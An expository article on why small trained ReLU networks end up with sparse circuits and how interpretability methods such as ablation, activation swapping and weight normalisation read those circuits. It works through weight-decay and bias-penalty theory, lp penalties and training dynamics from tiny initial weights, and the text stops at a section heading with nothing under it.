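# How Small Neural Networks Arrive at Sparse Circuits, and How Those Circuits Are Read from the Weights

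## Small networks, sparsity and what an explanation must show

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets so that the function's outputs match a set of examples. Researchers study some very small networks, with as few as ten weights, on tasks with known right answers, such as adding numbers on a clock face, finding the second-largest number in a list, or deciding whether an odd number of bits are on. Once trained, these networks often compute their answers using only a few neurons, connections or frequencies. A subset of neurons and connections that carries out an identifiable computation is called a circuit, and researchers can occasionally write one down as a formula. The study of circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. A neighbouring field uses proofs and experiments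 to study how training changes the weights, and a full account of a sparse circuit needs both fields.

### A network with two neurons

The usual starting point is the two-layer network:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂·ReLU(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘ·ReLU(wₘ·x + bₘ)

Each term is one neuron. It multiplies the inputs x by its input weights w, adds a bias b, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by an output weight a. ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the network has several outputs, each neuron has one output weight for each. The two layers are the input weights and the output weights. Some authors, including Martinet and Bungert (2026) in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, call this a network with one hidden layer. Martinet and Bungert also add a constant to the sum.

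A network with one input x and two neurons computes the absolute value of x if its input weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, both biases are zero and both output weights are 1. Its output is then ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). At x = 3 the neurons give 3 and 0, and at x = −2 they give 0 and 2. The graph is two straight lines that meet in a kink at zero, where each neuron switches on or off.

### How training sets the weights

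The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples, for instance as an average squared difference. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it: θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ is the list of weights, L the loss and η the step size. Common variants such as Adam also adjust the step for each weight separately. The starting values, or initialisation, are usually random, and their typical size matters a great deal. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that anyone who runs the procedure can record every weight and every gradient. Training is still hard to understand because so many of these numbers interact.

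Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss equal to λ/2 times the sum of all squared weights. Under plain gradient descent, this shrinks every weight by the same small fraction at each step, so a weight keeps its size only if the gradient of the original loss offsets the shrinkage. This tends to leave few neurons in use.

Researchers normally hold back some examples from training to test whether the network generalises. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalises to the held-back examples only much later. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) traces the first report to Power and colleagues in 2022, who used small algorithmic datasets. The delay that counts as grokking is a matter of convention. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) requires test accuracy to first pass 95% at least 500 epochs (passes through the training data) after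 training accuracy reaches 100%.

The cause of the delay is less settled than the definition. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) summarises an older account, in which a network that starts with large weights soon fits the training examples but generalises only after weight decay has gradually shrunk those weights. In the experiments in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), weight decay also appeared to be the dominant factor. But Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, proved that grokking can happen without it. Their model has one weak input that determines the answer exactly and many inputs of pure noise. Training fits the noise quickly and the weak signal slowly, which produces the delay even when the weight decay λ is 0, while too much weight decay keeps test accuracy from ever reaching its target. The model is linear in its inputs,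 so it provides little evidence about which mechanism operates in a ReLU network, but it does mean that we cannot identify the cause from the shape of a learning curve.

### Few neurons, few weights, few frequencies

A network is sparse if it has few nonzero parts. The parts may be neurons (few of them affect the output), weights (few connections differ from zero) or frequencies. To define the last of these, suppose the inputs are the numbers 0 to 22, and each neuron has one input weight for each number. Listed in order, a neuron's 23 weights make a jagged curve, which the discrete Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of cosine waves. The neuron is sparse in frequency if one or a few of these waves are enough to reproduce the curve.

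He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 23, giving the remainder after division by 23. The input weights of every neuron traced a single cosine wave. Each neuron is therefore sparse when described as a wave, because three numbers (frequency, height and horizontal shift) replace 23 weights. The weights themselves are almost all nonzero, since a cosine wave sampled at 23 points can be exactly zero at no more than one of them. The layer as a whole is dense even when described in waves, because all 512 neurons take part with similar strength and together cover all 11 available frequencies.

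Conversely, a network can use every neuron but few of its weights. For example, if each of a thousand neurons reads a different one of a thousand inputs, the network uses only a thousandth of the possible input weights. Sparsity can also vary within a real network. In one 16-neuron network from *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of tiny trained networks, five neurons have few strong connections, while most of the other eleven are more densely wired.

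Even counting neurons takes some care, because a trained neuron is rarely at exactly zero. Sager's group measured the length of each neuron's vector of output weights and computed an effective count:

effective count = (sum of the lengths)² / (sum of the squared lengths)

The effective number of neurons is the square of the sum of their lengths, divided by the sum of their squared lengths. Ten neurons of equal length count as 10, while two neurons with lengths 3 and 1 count as 16/10, or 1.6. In networks that add modulo 31, with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, ordinary training gave about 154 effective neurons in that layer and a modified training rule gave about 254. By every check the group made, both networks used the same method, based on a few frequencies, so the task does not determine how many neurons carry out the method.

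### The same function from different weights

A count based on output weights has a weakness. For any positive t, ReLU(t·z) = t·ReLU(z), and therefore

a·ReLU(w·x + b) = (a/t)·ReLU(t·w·x + t·b)

Multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number t and dividing its output weight by t doesn't change the network's function. (A negative t would not work, since ReLU(−z) and −ReLU(z) are different functions.) If one neuron in the absolute-value network is rescaled with t = 100, it has input weight 100 and output weight 0.01, while the other still has 1 and 1. The effective count drops from 2 to about 1.02, although the network still needs both neurons. Sager and colleagues therefore also computed a version that weights each neuron by how active it is, which rescaling cannot alter. Over eight training runs, this version rose from 34% of the layer to 81% under the modified rule, while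 the simpler measure rose from 60% to 99%. The difference between the rules is real, but the figure of 254 neurons out of 256 overstates how even the spread is.

Before comparing two sets of weights, a researcher has to put them in a standard form. One choice is to divide w and b by the length of w, ‖w‖, and multiply a by it. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, describes each neuron this way, by a direction w/‖w‖ and a coefficient a·‖w‖. With a single input, every w becomes +1 or −1, and the kink's position can be read directly from the bias. The order of the neurons is also arbitrary, so *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) treats reordering as a symmetry alongside rescaling.

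Putting a network in a standard form still does not make its weights unique. Between −1 and 1, the absolute value of x equals both ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(2 − x) − 2. The second network has kinks at 0 and 2, the latter outside the range of the data, and no rescaling or reordering turns it into the first. It follows from two facts that Martinet and Bungert use in their proofs: ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z, and on a bounded region a single neuron plus a constant can produce any straight line.

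### Tools for reading a network

Standardising a network and changing its basis, for example with a Fourier transform, both rewrite the network without changing what it computes. These rewrites can make a pattern visible, but showing that the output depends on the pattern requires intervening on the network.

Ablation removes a component, or fixes it at a constant value, to see what depends on it. Deleting the second neuron of the absolute-value network leaves the answers for positive x correct but gives zero for every negative x, so that neuron supplies the answers for negative x. In larger networks, a neuron that matters can look idle when it is removed, because other neurons may compensate for it. Pruning removes as much as possible while preserving performance, which shows that what remains is enough. How much remains depends on more than the task. Sager and colleagues found that their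 concentrated networks could lose more neurons to deliberate pruning, while the evenly spread ones tolerated random deletion better, although both implemented the same method.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. They then ran every possible sub-network with the rest of the network deleted. Eighty-five of them reproduced XOR perfectly, and each allowed, on average, more than 500 consistent ways of labelling its neurons as logic gates. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise the group added, so matching its outputs is a weak test. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of rival explanations, but choosing the sparsest circuit did not narrow them to one. A better requirement is that an explanation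 be faithful, meaning that it describes how the original network computes its outputs and leaves out only what makes no difference.

Swapping activations comes closer to this, because the rest of the network stays in place. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd. They ran each network on two sequences, copied the activations of a set of neurons from one run into the other, and checked whether the output followed the sequence the activations came from. All 30 networks were 100% accurate. The smallest set that passed this test more than 90% of the time contained two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These sizes depend partly on the 90% cut-off, and in some networks the size changed during training while accuracy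 did not. Still, networks trained on the same task reached perfect accuracy with different circuits.

The most demanding exercise is to build a copy by hand, choosing the weights based on how the circuit is thought to work. If the copy works, that explanation is sufficient for the task, but the trained network may still work differently. For the 16-neuron network, which is 95.3% accurate, ARC built a 22-neuron version that reaches 99%, but could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the copy. ARC therefore asks for something stricter, a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy, calculated from its weights without running it on sampled inputs.

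Such accounts usually describe a network in terms of circuits, but researchers have also described networks in other ways. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions work from the 1990s that grouped a recurrent network's internal states and described the network as a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states.

### Reading a circuit and explaining its origin

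All of these tools apply to a network that has finished training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that most interpretability work answers "what computations does this model perform?" and leaves open "why did these computations develop?" Simon and colleagues make much the same criticism. A formula would convincingly explain what a network computes if it fit the weights in standard form, reproduced the network's outputs, including its mistakes, and predicted the effects of ablation or swapping. It still would not explain why training produced those weights rather than others that perform the task equally well.

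In Wang's construction, two networks start and finish with the same function, but one ends up dense in neurons and the other as sparse as possible. The target is a single ReLU neuron, and each network has eight trainable neurons that start out identical in standard form, each with coefficient 1/8. In the limit of infinitely small training steps, a neuron's value of a² − ‖w‖², where a is its output weight and w its input weights, never changes and controls how fast its direction can turn. In the first network, all eight neurons share the same value, so they all turn towards the target and each ends up with an eighth of it. The second network rescales the neurons, which leaves the initial function unchanged but gives one neuron a large output weight relative to its input weights and the other seven the opposite imbalance. That neuron turns quickly and fits the target, so little error is left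 to move the other seven, and their coefficients fall to zero.

The standard form is the right one for reading a circuit, but it discards scale, which decides the outcome here. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, starting directions within 60 degrees of the target and a sufficiently large imbalance. It shows that scale alone can decide which neurons survive, but does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary training.

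For ordinary training, the natural evidence is a comparison of runs that differ in one ingredient. *Grokking Can Be Steered* makes such a comparison with its modified rule. Sager and colleagues kept the data, starting weights, loss and optimiser the same and changed only the size of the gradient for each neuron's input weights, setting it to the layer's average while preserving its direction. This raised the effective count from about 154 to 254 and lowered test accuracy by about two percentage points. They propose that under ordinary training a neuron stays in use only while its gradient is large compared with the pull of weight decay. The timing in the unmodified runs fits this explanation, since nearly all neurons were in use when the network first fitted its training set, the count fell during the grokking delay, and it barely moved afterwards.

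Forecasts made before a run ends are another kind of evidence, although Biderman and colleagues warn that someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what drives it. An intervention is less likely to change the outcome in the expected direction by accident, but it explains only what it changes. For example, equalising the gradients explains how many neurons perform modular addition, but not why they learn cosine waves, since the same waves appeared under every training rule that led to grokking.

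## Why a weight penalty leaves few neurons when fitting points on a line

Weight decay is a likely reason when a trained network ends up using few neurons. Its effect is easiest to calculate for a network with one input whose output must pass through a few given points. The graph of that output is made of straight pieces joined at kinks. A neuron a·ReLU(w·x + b) has its kink at x = −b/w, where the slope changes by a·|w|. To simplify the algebra, researchers often add a straight line s·x + k to the output and leave it out of the penalty. This is called a free skip connection. ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) differ only by z, which the free line can absorb, so it doesn't matter which side of its kink a neuron is active on. Apart from the free line, the function is determined by its kinks, each with a position τ and a slope change c.

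A wide network can fit the same points with infinitely many functions. A function's norm cost is half the smallest sum of squared weights a network needs to represent it. Of the functions that pass through every point, the minimal-norm fit is the one with the lowest norm cost. Whether this fit has few kinks depends on whether the penalty includes the biases.

### From squared weights to slope changes

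Suppose first that the penalty covers a and w but not b. One neuron then adds ½(a² + w²) to the cost. Rescaling the neuron by a factor t changes neither the function nor the product |a|·|w|, but it does change the cost:

½(a² + w²) = |a|·|w| + ½(|a| − |w|)²

The last term is zero when |a| = |w| and positive otherwise. The lowest penalty is therefore |a|·|w|, the size of the slope change. For example, a neuron with a = 4 and w = 1 has a penalty of 8.5. Rescaling it with t = 2 gives a = w = 2, which lowers the penalty to 4 and keeps the slope change at 4.

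Summed over the neurons, the norm penalty equals the total change of slope, |c₁| + |c₂| + …, as Savarese and colleagues showed in 2019. The step from squares to absolute values matters because a penalty on squared slope changes would be lower when a change is split among many neurons. Ten kinks of size 0.1 would then incur a tenth of the penalty of one kink of size 1. With absolute values, the penalty is the same in both cases.

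That removes the incentive to spread the slope change over many kinks, but adds no incentive to concentrate it in a few. Two kinks at 1 and 3, each changing the slope by 1, have a total penalty of 2, and so does one kink at 2 that changes the slope by 2. *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra* (Park, Pelakh and Wojtowytsch, 2023) gives an example in which a continuum of functions tie. The function must equal |x| outside the interval from −1 to 1 but is unconstrained inside it. Its slope has to rise from −1 to 1 somewhere in the gap, so the penalty is at least 2, and every convex curve that fills the gap has a penalty of exactly 2. One such curve is |x| itself, with its single corner. Another is a smooth bowl, which a network can only approach by using more and more neurons.

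The same happens with separate data points. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023) note in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* that joining neighboring points with straight lines is among the fits with the lowest penalty when the penalty excludes the biases.

### Adding the bias

Now let the penalty include b, so that one neuron costs ½(a² + w² + b²). The argument about rescaling works as before with √(w² + b²) in place of |w|, and the lowest cost is |a|·√(w² + b²). Since the kink is at τ = −b/w, b² equals w²τ², and the cost becomes

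|a|·|w|·√(1 + τ²) = |c|·√(1 + τ²)

A kink at zero still costs its slope change, but a kink at 3 costs more than three times as much.

The two earlier kinks at 1 and 3, each with slope change 1, cost √2 + √10 = 1.414 + 3.162 = 4.576. One kink at 2 with slope change 2 costs 2·√5 = 4.472. The corresponding functions are ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 3) and 2·ReLU(x − 2). Both are 0 up to x = 1 and 2x − 4 from x = 3 onwards, so they differ only between 1 and 3. If no data point lies strictly between 1 and 3, merging the kinks lowers the cost and the network still fits the data. A data point at 2 would prevent this, because the first function is 1 there and the second is 0.

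Merging two kinks lowers the penalty because of the triangle inequality. We can draw each kink as an arrow with coordinates (c, −cτ), whose length, |c|·√(1 + τ²), is the kink's penalty. The arrows for the two kinks are (1, −1) and (1, −3), and the arrow for the merged kink is their sum, (2, −4). One side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together, so merging two kinks that bend the same way lowers the penalty unless they are already in the same place. Without the bias penalty, only the first coordinate counts, so the total penalty is 2 both before and after merging.

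When two kinks bend in opposite directions, adding their arrows can put the merged kink on the far side of a data point. Suppose there are data points at 1 and 3 and none between them, and the slope rises by 2 at x = 1 and falls by 1 at x = 2. Adding the arrows would put a single kink at 0. Cancelling only part of the rise against the fall can instead leave a rise of 1.5 at x = 1 and a fall of 0.5 at x = 3. This gives the same function outside the gap and reduces the cost from 5.06 to 3.70. The second kink is now on a data point, so no kink remains between the two points.

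The saving from merging two kinks depends heavily on how far they are from zero. Merging kinks at −1 and 1 lowers the penalty from 2.83 to 2, while merging kinks at 1 and 3 saves only 0.10, and merging kinks at 101 and 103 saves about a millionth. The merged function has the lowest penalty in all three cases, but I expect the last difference to be far too small to affect an actual training run, so centring the inputs first may matter.

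### When the cheapest fit has the fewest kinks

In *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, Boursier and Flammarion (2023) proved that, with an unpenalised skip connection, the smallest norm penalty needed to represent any function with bounded slopes is its total change of slope weighted by √(1 + x²). For a smooth curve this is the integral of |f″(x)|·√(1 + x²). By merging kinks in the way just described, they also proved that a minimal-norm fit to n points has at most one kink per gap between neighbouring points, so at most n − 1 in total. There is no such limit without the bias penalty.

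The minimal-norm fit is also unique, whatever the data. Boursier and Flammarion showed this by describing each candidate by its slopes at the data points. Between two neighbouring points there is at most one kink, which has a position and a size. Because the function must hit the next point, only one of these two numbers is free. Each gap's contribution to the norm then depends only on the slopes at its two ends. This allowed them to find the best fit step by step, by calculating the smallest norm needed to fit the remaining points from each possible slope, and they showed that only one sequence of slopes attains the minimum.

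Only the function is unique, and different sets of weights can produce it with the same penalty. Splitting a neuron into two half-sized neurons with the same kink doesn't increase the penalty once both are optimally rescaled. The penalty therefore limits the number of different neurons, and a minimal-norm network can have hundreds of active neurons provided that they share a few kinks. In Wang's construction, a network in which eight neurons each carry an eighth of the target has no larger a penalty than one in which a single neuron carries all of it.

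Having at most n − 1 kinks is not very sparse, since joining the points with straight segments needs only n − 2. The smallest possible number depends on the runs of successive points at which the joined segments bend the same way. One kink can replace two successive bends in a run if it is placed where the segment before the first bend and the segment after the second would meet when extended. Boursier and Flammarion proved that a run of k bends needs k/2 kinks, rounded up, and that the minimal-norm fit attains the smallest possible total if no run has more than three bends. In one of their examples, joining the points took seven kinks and the minimal-norm fit took four. They computed that fit directly instead of training a network.

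Without the condition on runs, the minimal-norm fit may not be the sparsest. For example, the six points (−3, 3), (−2, 1), (−1, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) form a bowl. The line connecting them bends upwards by 1 at each of the four inner points, but two kinks are enough to fit them. The only fit with two kinks has them at −1.5 and 1.5, with slope change 2 each, and has a penalty of 7.21. Merging only the middle two bends instead gives kinks at −2, 0 and 2, with slope changes 1, 2 and 1, and a penalty of 6.47. This merge lowers the penalty more than the two outer merges combined, because the middle gap is wider and includes zero, where merging lowers the penalty most.

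When Boursier and Flammarion generated random data with longer runs, such as 35 points that all lie on a convex curve, the minimal-norm fit was rarely among the sparsest. It seemed able to have close to 34 kinks, although 17 would be enough. Data from a smooth curve such as a parabola can easily contain runs like this, but data from a function with a few straight pieces satisfy the condition. The theorem is therefore most useful when the underlying function is already simple.

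This restriction does not apply to classification, where each point has a label of +1 or −1 and the output only needs the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1. Boursier and Flammarion proved that with one input and a free skip connection, every minimal-norm classifier has as few kinks as possible.

They also trained networks of 200 neurons on a small regression dataset, with a penalty strength λ of 0.001 and no free skip connection. When the penalty included the biases, the trained function had two kinks, the smallest number that fits the data. When the penalty excluded the biases, the neurons' kinks were scattered, and the function was almost smooth in one place and had a clear extra kink in another. Repeating the experiment with a free skip connection gave similar results. This is one toy dataset, but the comparison is clean because only the treatment of the biases differed.

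### Penalties with an exponent below one

Another way to break the tie is to change the penalty itself. Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, studied the cost

|c₁|^p + |c₂|^p + …, with p between 0 and 1

For a network with one input, this penalty ignores the biases. With p = 1, it is the total change of slope. As p approaches 0, every nonzero term approaches 1, so the penalty approaches the number of kinks. For p between 0 and 1, one large slope change has a smaller penalty than two small ones that add up to it. With p = 0.4, for example, two kinks of size 1 have a total penalty of 2, while one kink of size 2 has a penalty of 2^0.4, or about 1.32. The reduction from combining kinks no longer depends on how far they are from zero.

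The three fits to the bowl show how much the choice of penalty matters:

| Fit to the six points | Kinks | Cost without biases | Cost with biases | Cost with p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the dots | 4 | 4 | 7.30 | 4.00 |
| Kinks at −2, 0 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 6.47 | 3.32 |
| Kinks at −1.5 and 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 7.21 | 2.64 |

Nakhleh and Nowak proved that any set of points on a graph has a threshold p* such that, for every p below it, the exact fit with the smallest penalty has the fewest possible kinks. For every p below 1, the smallest-penalty fit to N points has at most N − 2 kinks. If no run has more than two bends, every p below 1 gives a sparsest fit.

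The fits worth considering can differ only inside runs of three or more bends, where the function may pass through the run's inner points at any slope between those of the two neighbouring segments. As a function of these slopes, the penalty is strictly concave, like an upside-down bowl, so it is lowest at a corner of its domain. At a corner, the fit follows one of the two neighbouring segments at every data point, which leaves a finite list of candidates that is the same for every p. As p shrinks, each candidate's penalty approaches its number of kinks, so once p is small enough, a candidate with the fewest kinks has the lowest penalty.

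The same proof shows that the fits with the smallest penalty for p below 1 are also among those with the smallest penalty for p = 1. This guarantee is useful because minimizing only the number of kinks allows absurd solutions. For example, three kinks, at −1, 0.5 and 2, are enough to fit the points (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, 0), a test case from Nakhleh and Nowak. But moving the first kink to −1.9, and letting the function drop from 0 to −0.9 just after the first point, also fits all six points with three kinks. The slope change at that kink is 10 instead of 1, so any p above zero gives the second fit a larger penalty, even though both have the same number of kinks.

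In the version of the theorem for several inputs, the penalty covers every product of an output weight with an input weight or bias. Below the threshold, the fit with the smallest penalty has the fewest nonzero input weights and biases, but not necessarily the fewest neurons. Nakhleh and Nowak also showed that this fit has at most as many active neurons as there are data points. A threshold always exists, but they know of no efficient way to compute it.

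The values for which their proof works can be very small. If the sparsest network has m nonzero parameters, the proof covers exponents up to

p < log((m + 1)/m) / log(R/r)

where R is a bound on the size of the parameters and r is the smallest nonzero value among the candidate solutions. With m = 17 and R a thousand times r, this gives about 0.008. Larger exponents may well work, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

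### What a trained network actually reaches

All of these theorems describe the best possible network under a penalty, but gradient descent may stop at a different one. The loss has many local minima, and Park and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees that training finds the lowest, even with the penalty in the loss. Two results describe what happens to the best networks as the penalty shrinks, though neither describes how the weights change during training. Park and colleagues proved that the best penalised networks approach a minimal-norm fit as the network and the dataset grow and the penalty shrinks slowly enough. Martinet and Bungert proved a related result for a fixed number of neurons and any number of inputs. As weight decay shrinks to zero, the best weights approach the smallest ones that minimise the original loss. Their result covers a class of losses defined over a whole region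 of inputs, and they left open whether problems with finitely many data points always have a solution.

In Nakhleh and Nowak's experiment, training did not always reach the exact fit with the lowest penalty. They trained networks of 80 neurons for 100,000 epochs on the six points of their test case. For p below 1, they lowered the penalty by replacing it at each step with a weighted sum of absolute values, in which smaller terms get larger weights, so that weak neurons shrink faster. With p = 0.4, the network reached the three-kink solution. With p = 0.7, it kept one small extra neuron with a kink just before 0.5, although the three-kink solution is also the unique exact fit with the lowest penalty for that exponent. With p = 1, it also kept an extra neuron, which is less surprising because several exact fits then tie for the lowest penalty. Networks trained with Adam alone, or with a common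 form of weight decay, stayed much less sparse. All five networks started from the same random weights, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often each outcome occurs.

They also fitted ten random points with 50 inputs each. All three exponents gave sparser networks than Adam or weight decay, with p = 0.4 giving the sparsest, and all of these networks stayed within the theoretical limit for the sparsest solution. But nobody knows the true minimum for these data, so we can't tell from this experiment whether any of the networks reached it.

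Much less is known about networks with several inputs, such as those that compute parity. The merging argument still partly applies, since neurons that are active on the same data points can be combined. Boursier and Flammarion cite a 2021 result by Yifei Wang and colleagues that a minimal-norm network for n points needs at most n + 1 neurons, but this bound falls well short of showing that the network has as few neurons as possible. Boursier and Flammarion expect that describing minimal-norm fits with several inputs will be very difficult.

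Chizat and Bach proved in 2020 that gradient flow on a standard classification loss leads infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks to a minimal-norm classifier, even without an explicit weight penalty. For regression, Joshi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the corresponding effect of gradient descent was not well understood.

A sparse fit can also be inaccurate. Merging two kinks extends straight lines past the data until they meet, and the meeting point can be far from any data point. In the bowl, the minimal-norm fit dips to −1 between two points at height 0. When noise puts two very close neighbouring points at different heights, the line through them is steep and the spike next to them can be very large. Joshi and colleagues proved that for randomly placed noisy points, the average squared error of the minimal-norm fit grows without limit as the number of points increases, while the average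 absolute error stays within a constant factor of the noise with high probability. With evenly spaced points, both errors stay bounded. Boursier and Flammarion suspect that sparsity helps networks generalise, but acknowledge that the benefit remains unclear.

For one input, there is a good explanation of why the best network under a full weight penalty has few distinct neurons, but only a partial explanation of why trained networks do. The partial explanation may also leave out a second cause. Boursier and Flammarion found that when the initial weights were small, training gave sparse functions whether or not the penalty included the biases. They attribute this to gradient descent, which updates biases and weights in the same way and can keep both small even without a penalty on the biases.

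## Why neurons activate one at a time when training starts from tiny weights

Small initial weights can lead to sparse solutions even without a weight penalty, because of the order in which training changes the weights.

When a network starts with tiny weights, its loss often falls in steps. It stays almost flat for a long time, drops sharply, and levels off again. During a plateau, the network is near a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but some small change would still lower the loss. Most neurons are dormant at this stage, with weights too small to affect the output. The loss drops when one of them, or a group, grows enough to become active. Most of the theory describes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

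### Direction changes faster than size

With a squared-error loss, the neurons of a two-layer network influence each other only through the residual, which is the target minus the network's current output. While all the neurons are dormant, the residual equals the target, so each neuron trains independently of the others.

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe this movement with a quantity they call utility:

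utility = average over the data of (the neuron's output × the residual)

Suppose the data are x = 1 with target 2 and x = −1 with target 1. A neuron with a = w = 0.1 and no bias outputs 0.01 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1, so its utility is (0.01 × 2 + 0 × 1)/2 = 0.01. A neuron with the same a but w = −0.1 outputs 0.01 only at x = −1, so its utility is 0.005. Growing either neuron would lower the loss, but growing the first would lower it twice as fast.

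Gradient flow changes a dormant neuron's weights in whatever way raises its utility fastest. Write θ for the list of the neuron's weights and ‖θ‖ for its length. Doubling all the weights of a ReLU neuron quadruples its output, and therefore its utility, which makes the gradient proportional to ‖θ‖. The speed at which the neuron turns is the sideways part of the gradient divided by ‖θ‖, so the length cancels. The length itself changes at the speed

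d‖θ‖/dt = 2·‖θ‖·U

where U is the utility the neuron would have at length 1. A neuron of length 0.001 therefore turns as fast as one of length 0.1, but its length grows a hundred times more slowly. It needs about ten doublings to reach length 1, and a few are usually enough for its direction to settle. By the time the neuron affects the output, it already points in a direction that correlates with the residual.

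### Alternating between turning and fitting

Kunin's group turned this picture into an algorithm, Alternating Gradient Flows, that approximates training from tiny weights:

1. All neurons start dormant, so the residual is the target.
2. Each dormant neuron turns to raise its utility, and the algorithm adds up that utility over time. The first neuron whose total reaches a threshold becomes active.
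3. The active neurons jointly minimise the loss while the dormant ones wait. An active neuron can shrink back to zero here and become dormant again.
4. Whatever the active neurons fail to fit is the new residual. It gives every dormant neuron a new utility, and the algorithm returns to step 2.

The algorithm stops when no dormant neurons remain or the loss has reached a local minimum. Step 2 corresponds to a plateau in the loss and step 3 to a drop, so running the algorithm predicts when the loss will fall and by how much.

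In the example with two data points, the first neuron to activate fits the target at x = 1. The residual there becomes zero, and so does the utility of every dormant neuron that responds only at x = 1. These neurons stop growing, while those that respond at x = −1 keep growing. Training therefore stops driving the growth of neurons that would repeat what the network has already learned.

The accumulated utility a neuron needs to activate depends on its initial length ‖θ‖. For a ReLU neuron, twice the accumulated utility has to reach ln(1/‖θ‖), which is 6.9 for an initial length of 0.001 and 6.2 for 0.002. When a neuron's output is a product of three weights, as in some simplified attention heads, three times the accumulated utility has to reach 1/‖θ‖ − 1, which is 999 for an initial length of 0.001 and 499 for 0.002. Chance differences in initial length can therefore matter much more in such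 a network.

### A race between two coefficients

The best-understood case is the diagonal linear network. It predicts y as β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, and each coefficient β is a product u·v of two trainable weights, which together count as one neuron. Under gradient flow,

du/dt = v·g and dv/dt = u·g

where g is the rate at which the loss would fall if β increased. If u and v start out equal and positive, both grow exponentially at rate g.

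Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the correct coefficients are 2 and 1, so the initial growth rates are also 2 and 1. If all weights start at 0.001, the first coefficient's weights reach 1 at time ln(1000)/2 = 3.45. The second coefficient's weights are then 0.001 × e^3.45, or about 0.03, and the coefficient, which is their product, is about 0.001. The first coefficient is therefore about a thousand times as large as the second, although its initial growth rate was only twice as large.

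This calculation keeps the growth rates constant, although they fall as each coefficient approaches its target. In the exact solution, the first coefficient goes from 10% to 90% of its final value between times 3.08 and 4.18, and the second between 5.81 and 8.01. The loss, defined as half the sum of squared errors in the coefficients, starts at 2.5, drops to a plateau near 0.5 and then drops to 0.

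Smaller initial weights make the steps sharper. With constant growth rates of 2 and 1, the race goes as follows:

| Initial weights | Time when the first pair reaches 1 | Second pair's weights then | Second coefficient then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 3.45 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

Learning coefficients one at a time gives a sparse network if the residual vanishes before the slower coefficients have grown. In the previous example it does not, and both coefficients end up nonzero. For a single training example with inputs 2 and 1 and target 2, any coefficients with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fit, including (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0, 2). The first coefficient again grows twice as fast as the second, and once it is near 1, almost no residual is left to drive the second. Starting from weights of 0.001, gradient flow ends at about (0.9995, 0.001),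 and as the initial weights shrink to zero, the endpoint approaches (1, 0).

That fit also has the smallest weight penalty, since the minimum penalty for writing β as a product is |β|. Woodworth and colleagues showed in 2020 that, for diagonal linear networks in general, gradient flow from vanishingly small initial weights finds the fit with the smallest total |β₁| + |β₂| + …. In these networks, training without a weight penalty therefore reaches the solution that the penalty would favour.

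In 2023, Pesme and Flammarion worked out the exact order and timing of the activations in this limit, and Kunin and colleagues later proved that their own algorithm gives the same sequence. The proof assumes that the inputs have no accidental linear dependencies and that each neuron starts at u = √2·α and v = 0, where α is the initial scale. Every coefficient then starts at zero and can grow in either direction. If α is 0.001 and g is 2, the neuron points within about one degree of its final direction after one unit of time, but its length is only 0.007. Because u² − v² never changes, a coefficient can switch sign later only by first shrinking back to its starting point.

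The match is less complete for other networks. Kunin's group conjectured, and found in simulations, that a fully connected linear network learns one independent input-output pattern at a time. Each pattern activates a combination of neurons, because the network can mix its neurons freely without changing its function. For an attention-only linear transformer trained on linear regression problems, the algorithm predicts that attention heads learn the directions in which the inputs vary most, in decreasing order of variance. The estimated wait for each direction is inversely proportional to the square of its variance, so a direction with half the variance takes about four times as long. The group also applied the method to modular addition, where the patterns are cosine waves. They have no general proof that gradient flow follows the algorithm as the initial weights approach zero, and they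 note that loss curves in practice often show no visible steps.

### ReLU neurons gather in a few directions

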